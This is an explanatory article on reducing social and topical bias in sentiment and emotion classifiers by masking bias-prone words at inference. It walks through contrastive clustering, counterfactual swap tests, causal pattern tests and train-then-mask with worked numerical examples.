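# Masking bias-prone words at inference to debias sentiment classifiers, and where it fails

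## What is a bias-prone word, and what does it mean to mask it?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of opinion and feeling in text. A sentiment classifier labels a sentence or short post as positive, negative or, in some cases, neutral. An emotion classifier uses labels such as anger, joy and fear, and may attach several to one sentence. Businesses run these programs on product reviews, and researchers and governments run them on social media to gauge the public mood. Many such classifiers treat certain neutral words as signs of feeling. Masking at inference is a way to correct this without retraining the classifier, by replacing chosen words in the text before the classifier processes it.

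The fault comes partly from how the field developed. Early systems relied on sentiment lexicons, dictionaries that give each word a positive or negative value. As Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*, statistical learning and then neural networks gained ground because nobody could write enough rules by hand. A person compiling a lexicon would mark "disgusting" as negative and give "mandate" no value, but a trained classifier learns its values from examples, and nobody checks them word by word.

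### How a neutral word acquires weight

A classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, hashtags or emojis. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels that people gave to thousands of example sentences. This procedure does not separate words that express an emotion from words that merely appear alongside it.

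In an invented training set of 3,000 sentences, annotators marked 1,000 as angry. "Mandate" occurs in 80 sentences, and 60 of those are angry because people were quarrelling about a mandate at the time. A very simple classifier that only counts words then scores the sentence "The governor announced the mandate". If the other words are equally frequent in angry and calm sentences, they don't affect the score, and the anger score is 60/80, or 0.75. (The base odds of 1 to 2, multiplied by a factor of 6 for "mandate", give odds of 3 to 1.) The decision threshold is the score above which the classifier reports an emotion as present, so it reports anger here at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

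Masking turns the sentence into "The governor announced the it". If "it" is equally frequent in angry and calm sentences, the score falls to the base rate of 1,000/3,000, about 0.33, and the classifier no longer wrongly labels the sentence as angry. The masked sentence is ungrammatical, but it is used only as input to the classifier.

In a modern neural classifier, a word has no fixed factor because its effect depends on the words around it. The training data still influences that effect in the same way. Poria and colleagues consider it unsettled whether newer networks learn how words combine to express sentiment or only pick up surface patterns.

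*Neural Contrastive Clustering* (Mowery, 2022) uses the term "correlation bias" for cases where a classifier treats a word as a sign of an emotion because the two occurred together in training, though the word does not express that emotion. Its examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic and include "virus", "mandate" and "hydroxychloroquine", a drug that became a subject of political dispute. *Contrastive Clustering* (Mowery, 2021) calls any token that is associated with an emotion without expressing it a "distractor", and observes that distractors are often the targets of the emotion, as when people are angry at a mandate.

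A bias-prone word expresses no sentiment itself but pushes the classifier toward a sentiment label. Its opposite is an expressive word, though the distinction is not always obvious. The annotators in Mowery's 2021 study counted obscenities and insults such as "liar" as expressive, but also "claimed" when a writer uses it instead of "said" to signal distrust. Neutral, uncontroversial words can also carry a slant. People rate both "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near "peace" and "health". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this effect as a test case.

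Human readers make the same mistake as the classifier. Mowery's annotators also looked for bias-prone sentences, which express no anger but could seem angry to a biased reader. For example, someone who writes that most people in some place were not wearing masks may be furious, or may only be describing the scene.

On 6,729 Reddit sentences of general pandemic discussion, Mowery found that an off-the-shelf emotion classifier labeled 46.8 percent as angry, while annotators labeled 26.3 percent that way. Anyone who used the raw output to advise a health ministry would have reported nearly twice as much anger as the annotators found. Correlation bias may not explain the whole excess, because the classifier was trained on Twitter data gathered before the pandemic, and unfamiliar text also causes errors.

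### People and topics

Researchers have used masking to try to reduce two kinds of bias. The first is bias toward groups of people, where a name, a gendered word or an identity word changes the score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls hiding identity words from the classifier "blindness". The second is correlation bias around controversial topics, which Mowery set out to reduce.

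Identity words and words tied to current controversies need different tests. A tester can replace an identity word with its counterpart, such as "my son" with "my daughter," and the score should not change. "Mandate" has no counterpart, so the tester has to pay people to judge whether sentences express any anger. Anyone can list gendered words today and use the list for years, but it is much harder to list next month's controversies.

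Neither kind of masking addresses bias that depends on who is writing, such as bias against a dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one popular emotion model wrongly reported anger in 25 percent of tweets in General American English and 60 percent of those in African American Vernacular English.

### Two hundred systems in 2018

The best-known demonstration of bias toward groups is *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). Its 8,640 sentences come from eleven templates, filled with first names common among African Americans or European Americans and with pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter". Seven templates also contain an emotion word ("The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking"), and four contain none ("I talked to Latoya yesterday").

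The systems came from a competition on emotion in tweets. Entrants had to run them on the template sentences along with the official test data, knowing only that the template sentences were of "unknown origin". Fifty teams sent in 219 sets of predictions. Each prediction was a number from 0 to 1 for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for valence, meaning how positive the writer's state of mind was.

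Such a test measures the counterfactual gap, the average change in score when one identity word replaces another. If "My daughter feels devastated" gets 0.70 for sadness and "My son feels devastated" gets 0.66, the gap for that pair is 0.04.

Depending on the task, 75 to 86 percent of the submissions consistently scored one gender higher than the other, and 76 to 92 percent consistently scored one race higher. Most systems scored sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher for joy and positive valence. The gaps were small, averaging at most 0.03 among submissions with a significant difference, though the largest gap on a single pair was 0.34. A shift of 0.03 will seldom move a sentence across a decision threshold, but it matters more to someone averaging scores over a million posts, because it is always in the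 same direction.

Even the submissions without a significant gender difference scored sentences differently when the gender changed. On the anger task, their scores moved by about 0.04, roughly twice as much as in the submissions that favoured women, but in no consistent direction. Most of the submissions with no consistent direction also did poorly on real tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a baseline that used single words and no data beyond the training tweets. It also showed a small gender bias, so the tweets themselves tied gendered words to emotions. Its race bias was almost nil and ran opposite to that of most submissions, which suggests that much of the race bias came from the outside resources the teams had added, such as pre-trained word representations and lexicons.

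Those systems are now obsolete; many were support vector machines or small recurrent networks. But *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still lists the sentences among the tests for current models.

### Large language models

Large language models, which many people now use instead of dedicated sentiment classifiers, are also biased. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European political news, a third each positive, neutral and negative. They excluded sentences that gave the original person away, for instance by mentioning an office only that person held. They then had seven models classify the sentiment toward the named politician in six languages.

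For each sentence, the researchers computed the entropy of the labels across all the names, which is zero when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels vary more. It was above zero for all 42 model-language pairs. Over the same sentences, Marine Le Pen's average score was −0.28, Donald Trump's was −0.23 and Jacinda Ardern's was +0.12. The larger models showed stronger bias than the smaller ones.

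They also tried a remedy that amounts to masking at inference, replacing each politician's name with a fictional one that matched the politician's gender, birth year and country of origin. The labels became more consistent, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Some bias remained, and the replacement names brought their own associations. The fictional women's names averaged +0.03 and the men's −0.01, and "Vladimir" repeatedly appeared among the names with the worst scores. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), which describes a system for measuring bias in news coverage, proposes neutral placeholders for politicians' names as a next step.

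A much larger follow-up, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), found a similar pattern. It collected 1.9 billion data points from sixteen open-weight models, using synthetic sentences worded so that the correct label is the same whoever the subject is. In units of the standard deviation across names, right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052 and those from the centre to the left averaged +0.040. The gap between the two groups is about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the effects were far bigger for some individuals (Trump was at −0.87). Larger models again showed more bias, and instruction-tuned models showed less. The audit left out GPT and Gemini because of the cost.

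The 2025 evidence on gender in emotion recognition is much weaker. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 captions describing a person in a scene, swapped the person's gender and asked six language models which of 26 emotions the person felt. They conclude that most of the models are biased on at least one emotion. But only four of the 155 comparisons they could compute were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5 percent level. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama had no significant differences. The test compares totals, so it would miss changes that cancel out, and Herbert and colleagues call their results "indicative rather than conclusive". I would not use them to argue for masking gender words.

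*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence of a gender difference, but one that masking cannot correct. The study used 1.7 million posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. Dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on posts by men. The difference lies in how the posts are written, so there is no gendered word to mask.

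Swap tests can also make a model's general sensitivity to wording look like bias. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), changing the patient's gender in medical questions flipped 14.9 percent of a language model's answers, but merely paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1 percent. A counterfactual gap therefore needs to be compared with a baseline from harmless edits. The entropy figures for politicians' names are open to this objection. The political lean is less so, because random sensitivity to wording would not keep favoring the same side.

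### Why leave the classifier alone?

Users of a biased classifier often cannot apply the obvious fix, which is to retrain it on better data. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of political reporting, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its developer's interface to rate the sentiment toward each party. Someone using a model this way can change the prompt and the text but has no access to the weights. Mowery likewise treated his classifiers as black boxes with unknown training data, so that the method would work on any of them.

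Even with access, retraining takes labelled examples, which are slow to make. For his later study, Mowery had 20,043 sentences annotated, which yielded 3,477 angry ones and only 263 that were bias-prone. A public health team that wants to know this week how people feel about a new rule does not have time to label data. Masking needs only a list of words, and Mowery's 2021 method, contrastive clustering, produces one without hand-labelled data.

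The argument from speed needs qualifying. A classifier trained before the pandemic cannot have learned to link "hydroxychloroquine" with anger from labelled tweets that never discussed the drug as a controversy. Words like "virus" mislead an old classifier because they already had bad associations and then suddenly appeared everywhere. New controversies cause bias once someone retrains on fresh data, and Mowery warns that a classifier trained on pandemic posts could pick up more bias-prone words than the old one had. Retraining in a hurry may therefore make the bias worse, particularly as emotion datasets already tend to tie topics to emotions.

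### Precision, recall and F1

Masking words can also hide real anger from a classifier, so any test of masking has to count both the sentences wrongly flagged as angry and the angry sentences missed. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences are angry, and a classifier flags 30, 15 of them correctly. It has wrongly flagged 15 sentences and missed 5 angry ones.

- Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are right: 15/30, or 0.50.
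- Recall is the share of angry sentences that the classifier finds: 15/20, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75), or 0.60. It stays low if either one is low.
- Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes. The calm sentences have an F1 of 0.87 here, so macro F1 is about 0.73.

Raising the decision threshold usually increases precision and never increases recall, so a single F1 figure always belongs to one particular threshold.

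A macro F1 of 0.45 can be a good result on a set made up only of bias-prone sentences. By definition, none of them is angry, so a single sentence misclassified as angry makes F1 for anger zero and keeps macro F1 below 0.5, however well the classifier does on the rest.

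## How are the words to mask chosen?

The most obvious way to choose the words is to list them by hand. For bias toward groups of people, such lists are short. Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, describe one with 50 terms, including "lesbian", "queer" and "transgender". Earlier researchers had compiled it by checking which terms were disproportionately common in hateful comments. Much of the research on choosing words comes from hate speech detection, where correlation bias leads classifiers to treat "Muslim" as a sign of hatred.

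### Lists written by hand

Hand-made lists can miss words that bias a classifier. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) compared a hand-made list of 25 words from earlier work with 32 words that their software picked out by tracking a hate speech classifier's mistakes. Only 12 words were on both lists. The hand-made list had "democrat" and "africans" but not "democrats" or "african". It left out "immigrant" and "liberal", which made the classifier more likely to label text as hateful, and included "race" and "brown", which had little effect. Cai and colleagues add that the words a classifier misuses vary with the dataset and even with the details of training, so a list that suits one classifier may not suit another.

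Some biased words would not occur to anyone choosing words to mask. A classifier that Badjatiya and colleagues tested gave "kat is a woman" a hate probability of 0.63, but "alice is a woman" only 0.23 and "my house is dirty" 0.86. One user name had become associated with hate because 13 of the 17 training tweets containing it were hateful.

For controversial topics, the list has to be much longer. For Mowery's hand-made list for pandemic discussions in 2022, an annotator went through the 10,000 most frequent tokens and marked 1,029 of them. At five seconds per token, the review takes about 14 hours.

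### Why counting is not enough

Badjatiya and colleagues also propose two ways to automate the choice. One is to rank words by how many training posts contain them and how many of those posts are hateful. This requires the training data, which people who use someone else's classifier rarely have. The other is to run the classifier on each word alone and record the score. If "muslims" alone scores 0.81 for hate, the word goes on the list. Anyone with access to the classifier's output can do this, although a one-word text is unlike most training examples.

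Either method will also pick out insults, because they accompany hatred at least as reliably as "Muslims" does. As a baseline for their own method in *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ranked single words by their statistical association with toxicity in online comments. The top ten were all insults, and no identity word made the list. Masking those ten words would hide much of the information the classifier legitimately needs.

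Badjatiya and colleagues suggest masking any word in a dictionary of abusive terms. The equivalent for sentiment would be a sentiment lexicon, but Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found this a weak guide. Their lexicon had about 7,800 entries but lacked "typo", which is a complaint in an e-book review. It also could not capture that "joke" is favourable when a person tells jokes and unfavourable when a reviewer calls a film a joke.

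*Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) instead removes the words most indicative of each topic, according to a topic model (a program that groups texts by subject). This would remove "hydroxychloroquine", but it could also remove words that express emotion. In one of the datasets, the topics included love, shame and fear, so a list of topic words would contain some of those words.

Mowery's contrastive clustering compares a word's link with emotion to its link with a topic, because neither link alone is enough to put the word on the list of words to mask.

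### How contrastive clustering works

The algorithm starts with unlabelled text. Mowery collected 10,000 sentences from Reddit, posted between November 2019 and June 2020, that contained keywords about COVID-19, such as terms for social distancing, quarantine and pandemic policy. Existing programs then sorted the sentences into 23 overlapping groups:

- An emotion classifier and a sentiment classifier from TweetEval, a benchmark for classifying tweets, picked out the angry sentences and the negative ones. These are the same classifiers that Mowery wanted to debias.
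- BERTopic, a topic model, assigned sentences to 20 topics, one of them about ventilators. Sentences that matched no topic with a confidence above 0.1 went into a 21st group.

For each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens, the algorithm counts the sentences that contain it and calculates what share of them falls into each group. It ignores rarer tokens, so they are never masked.

A raw share is misleading for a token with few occurrences. If a token occurs twice, and both sentences are in the anger group, its share is 100 percent, but that could easily be luck. Mowery therefore replaces the share with the lower end of its Wilson confidence interval. Roughly speaking, this is the smallest true share that is still reasonably compatible with the counts. For a token that occurs in n sentences, with a share p of them in the group, the lower bound is

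L = [2np + z² − 1 − z√(z² − 2 − 1/n + 4p(n(1 − p) + 1))] / [2(n + z²)]

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95 percent interval. This version includes a continuity correction, which lowers the bound slightly to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers. At the 95 percent level it gives these values:

| Sentences with the token | Of these, in the group | Share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
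| 17 | 13 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

So 13 sentences out of 17 count for no more than 60 out of 100.

Each token now has 23 lower bounds. The algorithm keeps the higher of the two emotion bounds, E, and the highest of the 21 topic bounds, T. It combines them into an expressiveness score:

- If E ≥ αT, the score is 0.5 + E/2.
- If E < αT, the score is 0.5 − T/2.

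A score near 1 marks a token as expressive, and a score near 0 marks it as a distractor. Suppose a token occurs in 100 sentences, of which 60 are in the anger group and 80 are in a single topic, and its bound for negative sentiment is no higher than its bound for anger. Then E is 0.50 and T is 0.71. With α at 1, T outweighs E, so the score is 0.5 − 0.71/2, or about 0.15, and the token is a distractor.

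The comparison includes the coefficient α because the groups differ in how many tokens have a high bound. Many tokens have a high bound for anger, but only a handful do for ventilators. In Mowery's tests the best value of α was 1, which leaves the comparison unchanged.

Tokens with similar ties to emotion and to a topic can score at opposite ends of the scale, even though the score looks like a degree of confidence. A token with E at 0.71 and T at 0.70 scores about 0.86, but swapping the two values drops the score to about 0.15.

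### Correcting a word by its neighbours

To reduce such errors, Mowery smooths the scores over words with similar meanings. FastText, a published set of word vectors, represents each word as a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which it appears, so words used in similar ways lie close together. For each token, the algorithm sorts the scores of the token and its nearest neighbours, then replaces the token's score with the one at position k = β(m − 1), rounded, where m is the number of scores and β is another coefficient.

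The best setting used nine neighbours and a β of 0.2, which makes k equal to 2. Mowery does not state the direction of the sort, but says β helps the algorithm label few tokens as expressive, which implies that the lowest scores come first. In that case, the token takes the second-lowest score in its neighbourhood, or the third-lowest if counting starts at zero.

Suppose that "virus" scores 0.90 because the classifier labels nearly every sentence about the virus as negative. If neighbours such as "infection" and "pathogen" score between 0.10 and 0.30, "virus" gets one of these low scores and no longer counts as an expressive word. The correction can also raise a score. If "incompetent" scores only 0.20 but the other words in its neighbourhood are insults that score above 0.80, it gets one of the high scores.

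Low scores count for more than high ones, though. Two or three low-scoring neighbours are enough to turn an expressive word into a distractor, and it takes almost a full set of high-scoring neighbours to keep it expressive. Word vectors also tend to place opposites close together, since people use "competent" and "incompetent" in the same contexts, so an insult could lose its protection from masking.

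In the last step, masking, Mowery ranks the tokens by how strongly they are associated with sentences that the classifiers labelled as angry or negative, and considers the top 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000. Every token in that set with a smoothed score below 0.5 becomes "it" in the classifier's input.

### What happens to ordinary words

The published formulas seem to have an odd consequence for words like "today", but this is an inference, because Mowery does not give scores for individual words.

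The 21st group, for sentences with no discernible topic, counts as a topic like the other twenty. It holds 6,729 of the 9,169 sentences that the annotators labelled, or 73 percent, while the largest real topic has 275. A word that people use at the same rate whatever the subject will therefore have about 73 percent of its sentences in this group.

Suppose "today" occurs in 1,000 sentences. About 730 have no topic, which gives a T of 0.70. Mowery's figures for each topic imply that the classifier labelled about 45 percent of all sentences as angry, so the bound for anger is about 0.42. Unless the bound for negative sentiment is above 0.70, "today" scores 0.15, the same as the topical word in the earlier example, and the algorithm masks it. Smoothing would not help, because "yesterday" and "tomorrow" are just as evenly spread.

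Leaving out the 21st group, which has no topic, would cause the opposite error. The highest topic bound for "today" would be about 0.02, far below its bound for anger, so the word would count as expressive. "Mandate" would too, if people mentioned mandates while discussing many subjects. With the group included, widely used words stay in the text only if the classifiers label roughly three quarters of their sentences as angry or negative.

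### The most biased words can escape

The emotion groups have a different weakness, because they come from the classifier being debiased. The token in the earlier example occurs 100 times, 80 of them in one topic, and it was a distractor when 60 of its sentences were in the anger group. If the classifier had a much stronger bias against the word and labeled 95 of the 100 sentences as angry, the bound for anger would rise to 0.88, above the topic's 0.71, and the score would become 0.94. The word would then count as expressive and stay in the text.

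The more biased the classifier is against a word, the more that word looks like an insult. From the classifier's output alone, the algorithm cannot tell a word that appears in truly angry sentences from a word that causes the label. Only the word's neighbours can correct the mistake, and they will fail if the classifier is biased against them too. This is quite likely for related words such as "virus", "infection" and "disease", which all had bad associations before the pandemic.

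Human labels for the sentences would break the circle, but they would also take away the method's main attraction.

### How accurate is the resulting list?

To check the scores, Mowery's annotators went through the 1,000 tokens most associated with anger and the 1,000 most associated with negative sentiment. Many were on both lists, which left 1,339 different tokens. The annotators marked 209 as expressive and 1,130 as distractors.

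The best macro F1 was 0.672 without smoothing and 0.753 with it. Distractors are so common here that labeling every token a distractor would score 0.46, so the algorithm is clearly better than a trivial rule but far from perfect.

Only 318 of the distractors are typical targets of emotion, such as "quarantine", "impeachment" and the names of public figures. The other 812 are irrelevant or ambiguous tokens, and Mowery's examples include "the", "next" and "today". In this test, masking "today" counts as a correct decision. The F1 score therefore measures how well the algorithm separates expressive words from all others, not how well it finds bias-prone words. If an algorithm agreed with the annotators on every token, 72 percent of the entries on its list would still be irrelevant or ambiguous.

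It is also unclear how much the comparison with topics contributes. Mowery tried setting α to 0, which switches the comparison off. Every token then scores at least 0.5, and the only question is how high to set the threshold for calling a token expressive. These are some of the macro F1 scores before smoothing:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics ignored (α = 0) | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
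| Topics given equal weight (α = 1) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.8, a rule that ignores topics does almost as well as the full comparison. It amounts to calling a token expressive if its bound for anger or negative sentiment is at least 0.6. The topics seem to provide a reasonable cut-off for someone who has no labels to help choose one. That is useful in a crisis, but a smaller contribution than the method's name suggests. Smoothing adds more, but Mowery's results do not include smoothing without topics, so their effects cannot be fully separated.

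Mowery chose the best settings using the same 1,339 labelled tokens used to measure accuracy. The 0.753 accuracy is the highest among 32 combinations of β and the number of neighbours. The tuning probably didn't inflate it by much, because the lowest of the 32 was 0.65 and most were above 0.70. For someone applying the formulas to a new subject with α at 1, a threshold of 0.5 and no smoothing, the nearest guide is the 0.617 that Mowery reports for those settings. Mowery leaves open whether the tuned values carry over to other data.

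The labelled tokens were also those most strongly linked to anger or negative sentiment. When Mowery considers all 10,000 tokens for masking, most have scores that no annotator checked.

### Choosing words by what they reveal about a person

For bias toward groups, a program can learn which words reveal a person's identity. He, Majumder and McAuley (2021) did this in *Detect and Perturb*, using 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme. Their system, DEPEN, rewrites sentences to hide a sensitive attribute such as gender or nationality, and its first stage is a form of masking.

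He and colleagues first trained BERT, a widely used neural language model, to predict the attribute from a sentence. The model bases its prediction on a summary of the sentence, and its attention weights determine how much each token contributes to that summary. The researchers treated these weights as a measure of salience and masked a fixed percentage of the most salient tokens in each sentence. A second model then filled in the masked tokens.

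In a sentence about a "lovely girl" who was "really popular in classroom", DEPEN flagged "lovely" and "popular" along with "her" and "girl". Few people would have put "popular" on a list of gendered words. But masking "lovely" also removes evidence of a favourable opinion that a sentiment classifier could use. A word's salience for gender doesn't show whether it matters for sentiment, so DEPEN would need something like Mowery's contrast to avoid masking "lovely".

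He and colleagues measured success by how well a classifier could still guess the attribute. For gender, its accuracy was 92 percent on the original letters. It fell to 75 percent after masking and refilling, which was no better than the 74 percent from simple rules such as replacing "he" and "she" with "they". For nationality, with four classes, the rules left accuracy unchanged at 75 percent, and masking with refilling brought it down to 64. The learned choice of words was thus worth the trouble only where nobody could write down the obvious ones. (The complete system, which also steers the new wording toward neutrality, got gender down to 52 percent, close to a coin toss.)

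The method doesn't transfer easily to controversies because it needs texts labelled with the attribute, and a new controversy has none. It also masks the same percentage of every sentence, including sentences that reveal nothing about the attribute. Its advantage over a fixed list is that the choice of words to mask can differ from one sentence to the next.

### Does the word express the emotion?

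A word is bias-prone if it does not express the emotion but the classifier's output depends on it. Contrastive clustering infers both properties from which words appear together, without testing either.

Wang and Culotta test whether a word expresses the sentiment by looking for nearly identical sentences that lack it. Their example is "spielberg", which goes with favourable film reviews because critics tend to like Steven Spielberg's films. For each sentence containing the word, their program finds the labelled sentence with the most similar context, comparing the five words on either side. One favourable review had "under the direction of spielberg", and its closest match had "under the direction of kevin" and was also favourable, so the name had made no difference. But "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was favourable and "it's rare to see a movie that" was not, which suggests that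 "refreshing" expresses an opinion.

Because good matches are scarce, Wang and Culotta combined the average difference with measures of how close the matches were. They trained a small classifier on these measures, using 200 to 300 words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 across datasets. Guessing would give 0.5. The words were difficult to classify because all of them correlated strongly with a label.

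The word classifier also worked on new subjects. It scored 0.74 on words from film reviews when trained on words from e-book reviews, compared with 0.78 when trained on words from film reviews. A team could in principle label a few hundred words once and reuse them in the next crisis, but it would still need labelled sentences about the new subject for the matching.

### Does the classifier depend on the word?

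Masking a word and measuring how far the score moves shows whether a classifier depends on that word. Cai and colleagues use this test in the second of two stages when building their list. They first compute, for each word, the share of posts containing it that the classifier wrongly labelled as hateful, and keep words for which this share exceeds 0.65. They then measure how much masking each remaining word lowers the hate score on average, and keep those for which the fall exceeds 0.45. The first stage leaves only about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary for the second, which takes more computation.

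They also prove that the first stage is not enough by itself. Suppose "mask" appears in exactly the same sentences as "mandate", and the classifier reacts only to "mandate". Both words then have the same share of errors, but masking "mask" would change nothing. The proof applies to any list built from co-occurrence, including Mowery's, because two words that always appear together have identical counts in every group and so identical scores before smoothing.

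The approach of Cai and colleagues also misses some words that bias the classifier, because it looks for errors. It did not flag "homosexual" and "transgender". Both words pushed the classifier toward a hateful label, but most of the posts that contained them were hateful, so that label was usually correct.

Measuring how far the score falls when a word is masked requires no labels, so a user of a black-box classifier could add this check to contrastive clustering. It would remove words like "today" from the list if masking them didn't change the score. It wouldn't help with the most biased words, because masking an insult would probably lower the score a lot too.

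### A causal test, and its result on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava published the most elaborate test of this kind in August 2026. In their test, a language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the text contains 'awesome' or 'brilliant'", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A statistical test keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and the ten best go on to the next step.

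The next stage tests whether the classifier uses these patterns. A language model edits each example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier exploits the pattern. A full run costs about ten dollars in language model fees.

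On comments labelled for toxicity, the classifiers exploited all ten patterns, six of which contained identity terms. Editing out words for sexual orientation lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 49 points, but this is an upper limit on the effect of those words because the edits often removed several patterns at once. The classifiers therefore used the identity words that correlated with the toxicity labels.

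They differed in another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, exploited six. A list based only on the training data would have been the same for both models, so it would have been wrong for at least one. The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test on both models, but the test may have been too small to confirm a real effect. Only 27 edited examples were available, and the probability fell by about 7 points.

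The sentiment results may count against any list built from correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on the standard film-review sets SST-2 and IMDB, with one BERT model and one training run. The ten patterns for each set correlated strongly with the labels. Their odds ratios averaged about 5, which means that the odds of the label were about five times as high when the pattern was present. BERT exploited none of the patterns that occurred often enough to test (five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB), and the average change in probability was less than one percentage point.

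But every one of those patterns consisted of sentiment words, such as "stupid", "worst", "superb" and "excellent", so the test did not cover neutral words like "virus" or "Spielberg". The edits also had to preserve the label, so a review that lost the word "terrible" still had to be a bad review, and BERT still classified it as one. BERT therefore did not depend on those particular words, though it may still use them, and deleting "terrible" without replacing it could well have a larger effect.

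Given this result, masking some words on a list like Mowery's may do nothing to reduce bias, because a strong correlation can exist without the classifier depending on the word. The result is not evidence that neutral words are harmless in sentiment classifiers. Testing that would require replacing "mandate" with "requirement" in sentences, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the anger score falls.

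## What happens in the classifier when a word is hidden after training?

In a linear classifier, masking a word removes that word's weight from the score and changes nothing else. The score s is the sum of one weight per word and a constant, the intercept, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability. Suppose an anger classifier has an intercept of −1 and weights of 1.5 for "mandate", 0.8 for "governor" and 0 for every other word. "The governor announced the mandate" then scores −1 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 1.3, a 79 percent probability of anger. Masking "mandate" lowers the score to −0.2, or 45 percent, so with a decision threshold of 0.5 the classifier no longer labels the sentence as angry.

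If "mandate" were deleted from the training data instead, the classifier would never learn a weight for it. But the angry sentences about mandates would remain, and because many of them mention the governor, training would attribute part of their anger to "governor". If the weight of "governor" rose to 1.4, the example sentence would score 0.4, or 60 percent, and the classifier would label it angry again. It would also label "The governor opened a bridge" angry, though that sentence has nothing to do with mandates and would have scored only 45 percent with the original weights.

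Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In linear regression, the remaining word gains the omitted word's weight multiplied by how much more often the omitted word occurs when the remaining word is present. If "mandate" occurs in 40 percent of the sentences with "governor" and in no others, "governor" gains 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, as in the example. For a logistic classifier, the formula is only approximate. The usual remedy is to keep the variable in the model during training, so that it gets its own share of the effect.

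### Train first, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, turned this cure into train-then-mask, a method for making fair decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. The method keeps a sensitive feature such as gender in the training data and hides it when the classifier makes decisions. Mowery cites their work as the precedent for masking words without retraining.

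They illustrate the problem with eight invented college applicants in two groups, A and B. The college is harder on group A. Of two applicants with an SAT score of 1400 and the same extracurricular record, it rejects the one from A and admits the one from B. But group A has better SAT scores overall, so three of its four applicants get in, compared with two of the four from B. A classifier that never receives the group column cannot attribute the rejection to group membership. Because high SAT scores are more common in the disfavoured group, it gives SAT scores too little weight and extracurricular activities too much.

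Ghili and colleagues define two forms of discrimination:

- Explicit discrimination occurs when two people who differ only in the sensitive feature get different scores.
- Latent discrimination occurs when the classifier reverses the order of two people from the same group, compared with the most accurate classifier that has access to every feature. Giving different scores to two people whom that classifier scores equally also counts.

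The definition of latent discrimination compares people within a group because they have the same value of the sensitive feature. Hiding that value should not change which of them ranks higher, so a reversal suggests that the classifier is using other features in its place. But the definition assumes that the most accurate classifier ranks people correctly within each group.

The theory applies to classifiers that are separable. With x₀ for the sensitive feature and x₁ to xₗ for the others, a classifier h is separable if

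h(x) = g(x₀, K(x₁, ..., xₗ))

Here K reduces all the other features to one number, and g combines that number with the sensitive feature. In a logistic classifier, K is the weighted sum of the other features, and g adds the sensitive feature's weight and applies the logistic function. K is enough to rank two members of the same group, even when the group is unknown.

Ghili and colleagues prove five theorems about classifiers that are free of both forms of discrimination, which they call fair:

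1. A fair classifier always exists if the model can give everyone the same score, since a constant score discriminates against nobody.
2. If the most accurate classifier is separable, masking its sensitive feature and adding the right constant, τ, to every score reproduces the decisions of the most accurate fair classifier.
3. If the score also always rises with K, or always falls with it, the masked classifier is fair whatever the value of τ.
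4. Under the same conditions, the τ that gives the highest accuracy gives the best fair classifier.
5. Under a slightly stricter definition, which forbids turning a clear ranking into a tie, a fair classifier can exist only if the most accurate classifier is separable.

The resulting algorithm has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on all the features.
2. Set the sensitive feature to the same value for everyone, for instance by treating all applicants as women.
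3. Find the τ that gives the highest accuracy on labelled validation data.

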